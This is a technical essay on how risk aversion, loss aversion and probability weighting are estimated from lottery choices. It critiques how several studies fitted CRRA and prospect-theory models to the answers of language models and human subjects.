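Some of the variation may come from lapses, meaning choices unrelated to any option's value, or from a tendency to repeat earlier actions, rather than from noise around a utility or a difference in taste. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both alongside choice precision. According to the paper, a fit that assumes perfect maximisation will attribute such errors to the preferences. In a lottery task, if a tenth of a language model's replies are unrelated to the question, some of them will choose a plainly worse lottery, and a fit without a lapse term can accommodate those choices only by lowering the choice precision κ or distorting the risk parameter.

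## Estimating risk aversion from lottery choices

In Holt and Laury's price list, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, option B pays $3.85 or $0.10, and only the chance of the higher prize changes from row to row. The last column below gives the r at which a CRRA chooser is indifferent between the two options.

| Row | Chance of higher prize | Expected value, A minus B | r at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
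| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | −$1.85 | none |

A chooser takes the safe lottery, A, in every row where r exceeds the value in the last column. With r = 0.5, the safe lottery has a higher expected utility than the risky one in row 6 (2.71 against 2.61) but a lower one in row 7 (2.74 against 2.94). This chooser therefore makes six safe choices, which show only that r is between 0.41 and 0.68. Row 10 offers a certain $2.00 against a certain $3.85, so a safe choice there is a mistake at any r.

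### Fitting all ten rows

Let p be the chance of the higher prize. Because the prizes stay the same, the difference in expected utility is a straight line in p:

U_A − U_B = (1 − p)[u(1.60) − u(0.10)] − p[u(3.85) − u(2.00)].

Under the logistic choice rule, the log-odds of a safe choice are κ times this difference, so they also fall linearly as p rises. Estimating r and κ from one list is the same as running a logistic regression of the choices on p. The value of p where the line crosses zero determines r, and the line's slope, given r, determines κ.

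A perfectly consistent chooser has no unique maximum-likelihood estimate. If the chooser picks the safe option through row 6 and the risky option after that, every r between 0.41 and 0.68 predicts all ten answers, and the likelihood keeps rising as κ grows without limit. The likelihood then adds no information beyond the switching point.

When a chooser switches more than once, the switching point no longer gives a single range for r. Suppose a chooser takes the safe lottery in rows 1 to 5, the risky one in row 6, the safe one in row 7, and the risky one from row 8 on. The first switch implies an r between 0.15 and 0.41, and the last implies one between 0.68 and 0.97. Counting the six safe choices gives 0.41 to 0.68, but ignores which rows they were in. The likelihood uses the whole pattern and is highest at r = 0.54 and κ = 4.3, where the predicted chance of a safe choice is 66% in row 6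 and 34% in row 7. Without the two out-of-order answers, κ would have no finite estimate.

Holt and Laury used the number of safe choices as their main measure, since most subjects who switched back to the safe option still had a clear division between safe and risky choices, with few stray answers on either side. They also used maximum likelihood to fit a utility function more flexible than CRRA to the cash choices. Dropping everyone who switched back lowered their noise parameter from 0.134 to 0.110 and raised r in their utility function slightly, from 0.269 to 0.293.

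For language models, position bias is a bigger worry, because it can shift the estimate of r as well as that of κ. If the safe lottery always comes first, an advantage α for the first option raises the log-odds of a safe choice by α in every row. In the example above, the log-odds fall by 1.3 per row, so an α of 1.3 adds one safe choice and raises the estimated r from 0.54 to 0.82. A model with that α would pick the first of two identical lotteries 79% of the time, which is a weaker bias than Buchanan and Foster measured in most of their models. Presenting every row in both orders removes the shift.

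### Why more risk aversion can predict more risk-taking

Estimating r is easier from a single list with its own κ, but researchers often pool lists with different prizes or estimate one κ for many choosers. This causes problems when CRRA utility is combined with additive noise. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that the predicted probability of the safe choice in such models rises with r up to a point and then falls.

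Consider $50 for sure against an even chance of $100 or $10, with κ = 1.

| r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Utility difference | Probability of taking $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $43.31 | 0.980 | 0.73 |
| 1 | $31.62 | 0.458 | 0.61 |
| 2 | $18.18 | 0.035 | 0.51 |
| 3 | $14.07 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

At r = 3 the chooser values the gamble at only $14, yet the model predicts that it will pick the gamble over $50 about half the time. This happens because, for prizes above one unit of money, the differences between CRRA utilities eventually shrink toward zero as r rises, while the noise stays the same size and so mostly determines the choice.

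With κ fixed at 1, the predicted share of choices for the $50 peaks at 73% near r = 0.5, so a chooser who takes the $50 61% of the time could have an r of 0.28 or 1. A share of 90% fits no value of r, and maximum likelihood will return about 0.5 however cautious the chooser is. Freeing κ doesn't help if this is the only question, because 90% fits r = 0.5 with κ = 2.2 and r = 2 with κ = 63 equally well.

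Apesteguia and Ballester's proof covers any independent, identically distributed noise added to the utilities, so the result also holds if normally distributed errors replace the logistic rule. It applies to every pair of lotteries in which a higher r moves preference from the riskier to the safer one, provided neither is better at every r. They also show that larger prizes bring the peak in the probability of a safe choice closer to the point of indifference. With Holt and Laury's prizes multiplied by 1,000, the peak is about 0.15 above the indifference value in each row. In row 5, indifference is at r = 0.15 and the peak is at 0.29.

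The predictions depend even on the unit of account. The proof assumes that no prize is below 1, which fails in dollars because Holt and Laury's smallest prize is $0.10. With amounts in dollars and κ = 1, the predicted share of safe choices in row 5 rises from 60% at r = 0.5 to 74% at r = 1 and 99% at r = 2. With the same amounts in cents, it falls from 98% to 74% and then 51%. A researcher who fixes κ, or puts a tight prior on it, therefore makes an assumption about r that depends on the currency unit.

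The bias is noticeable in real data. Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated r from the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. For the whole sample, the estimate was 0.66 in a model with additive noise and 0.75 in a model without the defect. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively.

### Separate noise for each chooser

Giving each person or language model its own κ does not fix the problem, because the two choosers in Sung and Wincelberg's example already had different noise levels. When all prizes grow by a factor k, a CRRA utility difference is multiplied by k^(1−r). If one chooser has a coefficient a and the other a smaller coefficient b, the second chooser's utility differences grow by a factor of k^(a−b) relative to the first's. A large enough k therefore outweighs any difference in their noise levels.

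The effect can be large. In the $50 example, a model with r = 2 and κ = 63 takes the sure amount 90% of the time, and one with r = 0.5 and κ = 1 takes it 73% of the time. If every prize is ten times larger, the first model takes it 55% of the time and the second 96%.

Sung and Wincelberg's result holds for many kinds of noise besides the logistic rule. Some pair of lotteries will produce a reversal even if the noise has a different shape for each person and varies from menu to menu, as long as similar menus have similar amounts of it. One exception is a constant error rate, where the chooser takes the better option with the same probability however large its advantage. Reversals then disappear if the more risk-averse chooser also makes fewer errors. But a constant error rate fits language models poorly, since their answers are most mixed when the options are close in value.

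### Other ways to add noise

The table applies three other error models from the literature to the same choice, with precision set so that all three predict similar shares at r = 0.5.

| r | Additive noise | Contextual utility | Random r | Noise on certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 67% | 64% | 66% |
| 1 | 61% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| 2 | 51% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 99% | over 99% | 97% |

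Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility divides the utility difference by the gap in utility between the best and worst prizes on the menu. This cancels the shrinkage and makes κ independent of the currency. It works for menus with three possible prizes, like this one, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail with more. It still works for the Holt–Laury list, which has four, because the risky lottery contains both extreme prizes and the safe lottery contains neither. Randomly generated lotteries may not have this structure, so the method can fail on them. The method also assumes that one extreme prize makes the whole comparison noisier, which might not be true of a particular language model.

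Random-parameter models, which Apesteguia and Ballester recommend, make r itself random. The chooser draws a value around some average r for each decision and then chooses without error. Here the chooser is indifferent at r = 0.22, so the probability of taking the $50 is the chance that the draw exceeds 0.22, which always rises with the average. However, no draw of r favours a plainly worse option, so one such answer gives the whole data set a likelihood of zero. Two subjects in Holt and Laury's experiment gave this kind of answer when they took the safe lottery in row 10 with hypothetical prizes. Researchers therefore add a small probability of choosing at random, called a tremble, which is another parameter to estimate. Under this model, mixed answers also reflect a mixture of tastes. The choices between moral violations that Wasson and colleagues studied mostly failed to fit such a mixture,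 though choices about money may fit better.

Adding noise to certainty equivalents has the advantage that κ is measured per dollar. When one option is a sure amount, a higher r lowers only the value of the gamble, so the predicted share choosing the sure amount must rise. With two gambles, the predicted share choosing the safer one can fall as r rises. For example, if both gambles pay $10 otherwise, an 80% chance of $50 is worth $9.22 more than a 40% chance of $120 at r = 1, $7.88 more at r = 3 and $1.37 more at r = 10. The gap shrinks because both certainty equivalents fall toward $10. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals between choosers can also still occur when noise is added to certainty equivalents.

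Their own remedy is to replace the single CRRA function with a weighted average of two, one with low and one with high risk aversion. The researcher must choose both functions in advance, then estimates the weight on the more risk-averse one. The utility difference is linear in that weight, so it can't rise and then fall as the weight increases. However, the estimate is a weight rather than r, so it can't be compared directly with published values of r. Sung and Wincelberg show that Holt and Laury's flexible formula, expo-power utility, does not solve the problem.

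With open-weight models, researchers can test these assumptions by measuring how the gap between the two answers' raw scores changes when all prizes rise tenfold. The gap should grow by a factor of 3.2 under additive noise with r = 0.5, by a factor of ten under noise on certainty equivalents, and not at all under contextual utility or random r.

### ChatGPT models in the role of survey respondents

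Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, fitted CRRA to the answers people and language models gave to the same questions. Their human data came from surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and told the models to answer as that person. They also asked the models to pay attention to expected values and to answer without explanation. They ran each question three times and took the majority answer as the model's choice.

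The Sydney survey had nine choices between a sure amount and a gamble paying 20 or 0.5, and the Hong Kong survey multiplied these amounts by 100. The Dhaka survey gave taxi drivers a ten-row list of choices between a gamble paying 8 or 6 and one paying 20 or 1. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's list. The estimates of r with English prompts follow.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
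| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

Song and colleagues conclude that both models are more risk-averse than people. That holds in seven of the eight comparisons, but o1-mini in Hong Kong was clearly less risk-averse than the human sample. Chinese prompts widened most of the gaps between the models and people. GPT-4o's risk-aversion estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, and o1-mini's for Hong Kong fell further below the human value, to 0.390.

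The two highest estimates are less precise than they look. In the Sydney and Hong Kong surveys, a CRRA chooser with r above about 1.36 takes the sure amount in all nine questions. GPT-4o's estimates of 1.387 and 1.620 are both above that limit, so we can tell from the answers that its simulated respondents were very cautious, but almost nothing about how cautious. The exact values must depend heavily on how the fit treated the occasional risky answer.

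Song and colleagues give the CRRA formula and describe r as a linear function of the respondent's demographic traits, but they do not state their error model, the rule that turns utilities into choice probabilities. This makes the figures hard to interpret. Taking the majority of three answers also removes some noise before estimation. A model that picks the safe option 60% of the time will have a safe majority 65% of the time, so the choices used for estimation are more consistent than the individual replies.

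A different error model would probably not change the ranking of GPT-4o and o1-mini in Sydney and Hong Kong, where their fitted values imply different answers to at least three of the nine questions. In Nanjing, the fitted values of 0.357 and 0.229 both fall in the interval for five safe choices, so typical simulated respondents of the two models would give the same ten answers. The difference between the Nanjing estimates comes from variation across respondents and from noise, and another error model could plausibly change it. In Dhaka, the two estimates did not differ significantly.

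Comparisons between cities are even less reliable. Amounts in Hong Kong were 100 times those in Sydney. Under CRRA alone, this scaling would not affect choices, but with additive noise it can. The gamble was on the left in Sydney and Hong Kong and on the right in Dhaka and Nanjing, and Song and colleagues do not mention reversing the order. A preference for either side would have raised the estimate of r in one pair of cities and lowered it in the other.

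These estimates describe how GPT-4o and o1-mini imitate people. They don't measure what either model would choose if asked for its own preference or told to invest for a client. The imitations were also too uniform across cities. The distribution of r among simulated respondents had a similar bell shape in every city, while the human distributions varied and some nearly had two peaks.

### Many utility functions, and an accidental test of the error model

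Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, asked six small open-weight models to choose between pairs of two-prize lotteries, and fitted a range of utility functions to the answers. They generated 10,000 pairs with equal expected values and 10,000 with different ones, mostly with prizes in the hundreds of dollars. They modelled errors as logistic noise on differences in utility, and judged each function by how often it predicted the model's choice on new pairs. They rightly criticise earlier work for interpreting fitted parameters without checking the fit.

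The table gives the accuracy on pairs with different expected values, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | CRRA | Epstein–Zin | Best function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 69.6% | Epstein–Zin |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.8% | 93.9% | Epstein–Zin |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 69.4% | CRRA |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 82.7% | 69.4% | CRRA |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 57.1% | 73.7% | Epstein–Zin |
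| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.2% | 31.2% | Expo-power (60.1%) |

The two best fits came from the "Instruct" versions, which have had further training to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models behave more like standard utility maximisers than their base models do.

Epstein–Zin utility comes from macroeconomics, where it separates aversion to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time. A single lottery has no time dimension, however. In Wang and colleagues' version, consumption in the first period is a tiny constant, and when the weight on the lottery is close to 1, as it was for Llama Instruct, the formula reduces to almost exactly

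U ≈ (Σ p_i x_i^(1−r))^(1/(1−r)).

This is the CRRA certainty equivalent, so for Llama Instruct, testing "CRRA" against "Epstein–Zin" compared two error models for the same preferences, one with noise on expected utility and one with noise on certainty equivalents.

For a given r, both versions rank every pair of lotteries identically and so predict the same choices. Their accuracies of 56% and 94% therefore mean that the two fits produced different values of r. The Epstein–Zin estimate was 3.53. One of the paper's sample questions shows why that value would be hard to reach with additive noise. One lottery pays $500 with 60% probability and $200 otherwise, and the other pays $1,000 with 30% probability and $50 otherwise. At r = 3.53 their certainty equivalents are $272 and $58, so the decision is easy. But their expected utilities differ by about 0.00001, and with κ = 2, a typical value under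 the prior, the predicted choice is 50–50 to within a thousandth of a percentage point. This assumes that amounts entered the formula in dollars, and Wang and colleagues mention rescaling them only for a different utility function.

Apesteguia and Ballester's result would lead one to expect a low CRRA score from a very cautious chooser, so Llama Instruct's low score is poor evidence against CRRA preferences. For the question about rankings, the result also means that an r of 3.53 from one error model cannot be compared with the 0.56 that CRRA gave for Qwen Instruct, and these fits cannot show how far apart the two models are. The 3.53 also may not reflect a considered attitude to risk. At such a high value, the ranking of two lotteries depends mostly on their worst prizes, so a model that simply avoided the option with the smallest number would look much the same.

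Some of the other estimates are uninformative. The prior on r allowed only positive values, so the fit could not have identified any model as risk-seeking. The prior had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, and the Epstein–Zin estimates for base Llama (0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.59) and Qwen Math (0.92 and 0.57) are almost the same, which suggests that thousands of answers added almost no information about r. The accuracy figures for Qwen 2.5 7B and its Instruct version agree to two decimal places for six of the seven utility functions, probably because of a copying error. The DeepSeek model was trained on reasoning, but it could write at most 50 tokens and was given examples that answered with a single letter, so its erratic choices are not a fair test of reasoning models.

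### How the numbers compare with people

Holt and Laury describe their subjects' r as centred on 0.3 to 0.5. At the lowest cash stakes, 26% made four safe choices, 26% five and 23% six. They also list estimates of 0.48 to 0.67 from laboratory auctions, about 0.45 from simple games and 0.56 from bids for timber. The estimates from Song and colleagues' four human samples range more widely, from 0.13 to 0.77.

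Most of the language-model estimates fall within or near these ranges. The two Qwen models have r values of 0.66 and 0.56 under CRRA, and o1-mini's simulated respondents range from 0.23 to 0.80. GPT-4o's respondents in Sydney and Hong Kong are exceptions. On Holt and Laury's list, an r above 1.37 means nine or ten safe choices, which only 1% of people made at the lowest stakes.

All of these language models are now old, and the Qwen and Llama models were small even for their time. The closest estimates for 2026 models are Buchanan and Foster's mean–variance coefficients, which are positive for every model but are based on a different utility function.

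The human benchmark also depends on the stakes when subjects are paid in cash. Holt and Laury's expo-power estimates imply a relative risk aversion of 0.30 at $2 and 1.2 at $180. For unpaid language models, the fairer comparison is with people choosing between hypothetical prizes, who averaged only 4.9 safe choices even at 20 times the original scale. GPT-4o looks more cautious compared with them than with people playing for hundreds of dollars.

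## Fitting prospect theory to choices over gains and losses

The lotteries in the last section offered only gains, and the fitted models weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities. In addition to the curvature of the value function, prospect theory has a parameter λ for the weight of losses and a parameter γ for the distortion of probabilities. Fitting software will estimate all three parameters from almost any set of choices, but a given lottery provides information about only some of them.

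### Two ways to fit the theory

The first route starts from certainty equivalents. The researcher collects them for many lotteries and uses nonlinear regression to find the parameters that best predict them. For a prize X with probability p, and nothing otherwise, the prediction is

C = X · w(p)^(1/a),

where w(p) is the decision weight and a is the exponent of the value function for gains. Choice precision κ doesn't appear, because the regression treats any inconsistency as error in C. The method needs a clear switching point, so choosers who go back and forth usually drop out of the analysis.

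The second method fits a, γ, λ and κ directly to the binary choices by maximum likelihood, applying the logistic choice rule to prospect-theory values. This method uses inconsistent answers as evidence, but its estimates depend on the same assumptions about noise that caused problems under expected utility.

### What each kind of lottery reveals

Lotteries over gains identify both utility curvature and probability weighting if the probabilities vary. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function to show what three choosers would pay for a chance to win $100.

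| a | γ | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | $4 | $37 | $86 |
| 0.88 | 0.61 | $15 | $37 | $68 |
| 1 | 0.525 | $20 | $37 | $62 |

The first chooser has a curved value function and undistorted probabilities, while the third has a linear value function and distorted probabilities. An even chance of a single prize can't distinguish them, whatever the prize's size, because all three choosers' certainty equivalents rise in proportion to it. A 10% chance does distinguish them. Adding a second prize also works, because an even chance of $100 or $50 is worth $74 to the first chooser and $69 to the third.

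Lotteries over losses alone say nothing about λ. Suppose option A loses L with probability p and option B loses M with probability q. The log-odds of choosing A are

κ(U_A − U_B) = κλ[w(q)M^b − w(p)L^b],

where b is the exponent for losses. Only the product κλ matters, so λ = 2 with κ = 0.5 predicts exactly the same choices as λ = 1 with κ = 1. Certainty equivalents are no better, since λ cancels from both sides. Adding lotteries over gains pins down κ, and the losses then yield a value for λ, but that value only records whether the chooser is more consistent about losses than about gains.

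To measure loss aversion (λ), the researcher needs mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss. If gains and losses have the same exponent a and the same probability weighting, a chooser accepts an even chance of winning G or losing L when G/L exceeds λ^(1/a). For Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, a λ of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88, the gain has to be about 2.5 times the loss. A λ of 1.5 with an exponent of 0.44 implies the same threshold, so the researcher has to estimate the exponent from other lotteries.

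### Estimates from 2024

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) described a lottery and seven sure amounts to each model, and asked it to accept or reject each amount. They covered 56 settings and repeated each one 100 times. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched between accepting and rejecting consistently enough to analyse. Neither distorted probabilities for gains, and both were less averse to risk over gains than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities for losses more than people do.

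The regression explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's certainty equivalents and 92% in GPT-4 Turbo's. Much of this fit is unsurprising, because certainty equivalents vary mostly with the size of the prizes, which any sensible formula captures. The sample prompt also included the gamble's expected value, which was −$95 for a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100. A model that merely compared each sure amount with this figure would look almost free of bias.

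*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used three price lists that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had designed for a study in Vietnam. In the first, the steadier option pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise, and the riskier one pays X with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise. In the second, the steadier option pays $40 with a 90% chance and $30 otherwise, and the riskier one pays X with a 70% chance and $5 otherwise. X rises down both lists. The third list has seven pairs of mixed gambles, which can each result in a gain or a loss.

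Two gain lists are necessary because of the trade-off in the table above. On the second list, a chooser with an exponent of 0.5 and undistorted probabilities switches to the riskier option at about $63, and one with linear value and γ = 0.61 switches at about $65. On the first list, they switch at $440 and $83 respectively, because curvature makes the long shot less attractive and overweighting its 10% chance makes it more attractive.

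Jia and colleagues turned each switching point into inequalities, found the range of parameters that satisfied them all, and took the midpoint. They ran the lists 300 times on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All three models generally showed the human pattern of risk aversion, loss aversion and overweighting of small probabilities, but to quite different degrees. Personal characteristics in the prompt also affected the results. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, became more risk-averse when assigned a sexual-minority identity or a physical disability.

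### Loss aversion at the edge of the search

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether prospect theory describes language models at all. They are a different team from the one behind *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. The team gave seven models the same 35 pairs, sampled each pair 256 times at a temperature of 0.7, and fitted the choices by maximum likelihood. They considered a fit reliable if the average gap between predicted and actual choice rates was at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R², which measures improvement over random guessing, was at least 0.10.

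| Model | Pseudo-R² | Average gap | a | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.092 | 0.332 | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.010 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.132 | 0.155 | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.570 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.067 | 0.257 | 0.503 | 0.896 | 1.909 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.225 | 0.161 | 0.598 | 0.867 | 1.213 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.206 | 0.115 | 0.447 | 2.888 | 4.000 |
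| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.225 | 0.134 | 0.495 | 0.814 | 1.499 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B fail both criteria. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models follow prospect theory more closely, but Qwen's 14B model fits worse than its 7B model on both measures. The evidence for the trend comes mainly from the 32B model and two commercial models whose sizes are not public.

For three of the seven models, λ ended at 0.01 or 4.00, the limits of the search. The first pair in the mixed list offers an even chance of winning $25 or losing $4 against an even chance of winning $30 or losing $21. With linear value, only a chooser with λ below 0.29 prefers the second gamble, which risks $17 more to win $5 more. An estimate of 0.01 therefore suggests careless answers to a few questions rather than indifference to losses.

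Qwen 2.5 7B has the smallest prediction error in the table but the least believable parameters. Its γ of 3.645 gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.03%. Its low pseudo-R² is not evidence of a bad fit, because the measure is higher when choices are more decisive. If a model split 60–40 on every pair and the formula predicted this perfectly, the pseudo-R² would be only 0.03.

The exponents look steadier, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and Wang and colleagues interpret them as consistent risk aversion. However, their choice rule has no precision parameter, which is equivalent to fixing κ at 1. In the last row of the second list, a risk-neutral chooser with κ = 0.045 takes the riskier option 92% of the time, and so does a chooser with κ = 1 and an exponent of 0.5. Noisy answers can therefore look like curvature, and seven similarly noisy models would get similar exponents.

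Wang and colleagues then replaced the stated probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", after using each model's choices to infer the probability that each phrase conveyed. The exponents changed little, but λ and γ shifted considerably. When words described the riskier option, λ for Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 1.21 to 2.01. Part of this shift may come from imperfect matching between phrases and probabilities. For that model, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although its choices implied 46%, and "almost certain" replaced 90%, although its choices implied 98%.

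The experiment also told models not to compute expected values, which a capable model would naturally do. Wang and colleagues wanted intuitive answers like those of human subjects, so they told models to answer without reasoning, except for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were allowed to reason but not to make this calculation. Their results therefore don't show how these models choose without these instructions.

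### Different parameters for the same choices

Ge and colleagues let the models reason and fitted two versions of prospect theory. The standard version has λ and a single κ. Their preferred version has no λ and uses separate values of κ for gains and losses. The table covers lotteries with stated probabilities, and its first three models are reasoning models.

| Model | a | γ | κ, gains | κ, losses | Standard a | Standard γ | Standard λ |
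|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1000 | 802 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 3.89 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.58 |
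| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 66 |

The experiment had only three base pairs: a 33% chance of 100 against a 34% chance of 96, an 80% chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500, and a 10% chance of 7 against a 20% chance of 4. Each appeared once as gains and once as losses. No option combined a gain with a loss, so no version of the fit could measure loss aversion. The λ of 1000 for GPT-5.1 comes with a κ of 1000 and only shows that the model answered the loss questions consistently.

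Curvature also trades off against weighting in the fits for GPT-5.1. The exponent is 0.87 in one version, which suggests risk aversion, and 1.33 in the other, which suggests risk-seeking. Both fit almost perfectly because both pairs of values, like a = γ = 1, rank all three gambles in order of expected value. The bootstrap interval for the first version, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't even contain that version's estimate of 0.87.

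The human estimates differ more between versions, although the mean squared error is 0.004 in both. The standard estimate of γ = 0.13 makes no sense if taken literally, because the weighting function would then give a 10% chance more weight than a 20% chance. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between versions to the confounding of λ and κ in losses. But when no gamble is mixed, the two versions are the same model written differently, with κ for losses in one equal to λκ in the other. The difference more likely comes from the limits on the parameters, the numerical search, and how little information three pairs of lotteries provide about a and γ. Ge and colleagues also advise against treating the values as precise.

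The contrast between reasoning and conversational models holds despite these problems because it concerns κ and the quality of the fit. In the preferred version, κ is above 700 for the reasoning models and below 250 for the others. The same difference appears within one model family. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had a κ for gains of 57 and a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual choice rates, while the version trained on mathematics had a κ for gains of 1000 and a correlation of 1.00. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main cause. The conversational models' low precision partly reflects sensitivity to order and wording, which the formula has no term for and so treats as noise.

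### Weighing gains against losses

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on λ because a third of its gambles were mixed. In June 2026, nine models chose between a sure amount and an even gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, split equally between mixed gambles, gains and losses. The table shows how often the models gambled when the gamble had a higher, lower or equal expected value. The last column gives λ from the mixed gambles.

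| Model | Higher | Lower | Equal | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% | 1.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% | 1.04 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 1.03 |
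| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 1.59 |

Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices none of the money-based formulas could fit, has the highest λ, and GPT-4o Mini, which accepted more than half of the unfavourable gambles, has the lowest. The other seven models have values between 1.03 and 1.19. Human estimates are much higher, at 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's students and 1.96 in a meta-analysis that Marks and Vollberg cite.

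Even these values need careful interpretation, because each mixed gamble was offered against a sure zero. Acceptance therefore depends on the ratio of gain to loss, and the exponent affects only how decisive the model's choices are at different stakes. Gemini 3 Flash has a fitted exponent of 0.34, which would make an even chance of £10 worth £1.29. A model with that exponent would refuse nearly every favourable gamble over gains, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97% of favourable gambles overall. The threshold ratio of gain to loss is easier to interpret than either parameter. For example, Kimi K2.5 would need a possible gain of about £1.12 to risk losing £1.

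The fit also allowed different exponents for gains and losses, which makes λ depend on the currency unit. If Marks and Vollberg had entered amounts in pence, the same choices would have given λ = 1.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.95 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, they also fitted a single exponent to all the choices, which avoids this problem. GPT-5 Nano's λ then stayed between 1.00 and 1.04. Kimi K2.5's was 1.07 when each gamble had its own prompt and 1.28 when all the gambles appeared in one list.

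A second task, about buying stocks before a news announcement, shows how a fit can produce false precision. In one condition, GPT-5 Nano bought exactly when the possible gain exceeded the possible loss. The smallest gain-to-loss ratio above 1 among the available amounts was 10 to 9, so with a linear value function, any λ between 1 and 1.11 reproduces all 1,350 choices. The fit nonetheless returned 1.106, with an interval from 1.101 to 1.115, an estimate that Marks and Vollberg rightly refuse to interpret.

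### Human-like values or a flexible curve

Marks and Vollberg compared five formulas, and a version of prospect theory best fitted the gambling choices of eight of the nine models. One explanation is that the models learned something like human valuation from human text. Another is that a formula with three or four adjustable numbers will fit any regular departure from expected value. Expected value is a special case of prospect theory, with a, γ and λ all equal to 1, so the theory would also fit very well a model that always chose the option with the highest expected value.

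For GPT-5 Nano, the second explanation, a habit of taking the sure option when both options are worth the same, is more convincing than a value function. The expected-value formula predicts even odds at these ties, but GPT-5 Nano usually took the sure option. Ties account for about 90% of the formula's shortfall in log-likelihood. Prospect theory raised the log-likelihood from −436 to −352, but a cruder rule reaches about −260, calculated from the shares in the table. That rule sets the probability of gambling at 99.9% when the gamble is worth more, 0.2% when it is worth less, and 14% at a tie.

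A rule of that kind would, by contrast, fit Kimi K2.5 much worse than prospect theory does, with a log-likelihood of −840 or below against −634, because the size of the difference between options clearly influenced its choices. Curvature alone accounted for most of prospect theory's improvement over expected value. Marks and Vollberg's expected-utility formula uses one exponent for gains and losses, so an exponent below 1 implies caution over gains and risk-seeking over losses, as in people. Adding this exponent raised Kimi K2.5's log-likelihood from −1,023 to −668 but barely changed GPT-5 Nano's. This is the best sign of human-like valuation in the study, although an exponent below 1 would also fit a model whose choices get noisier as the stakes grow.

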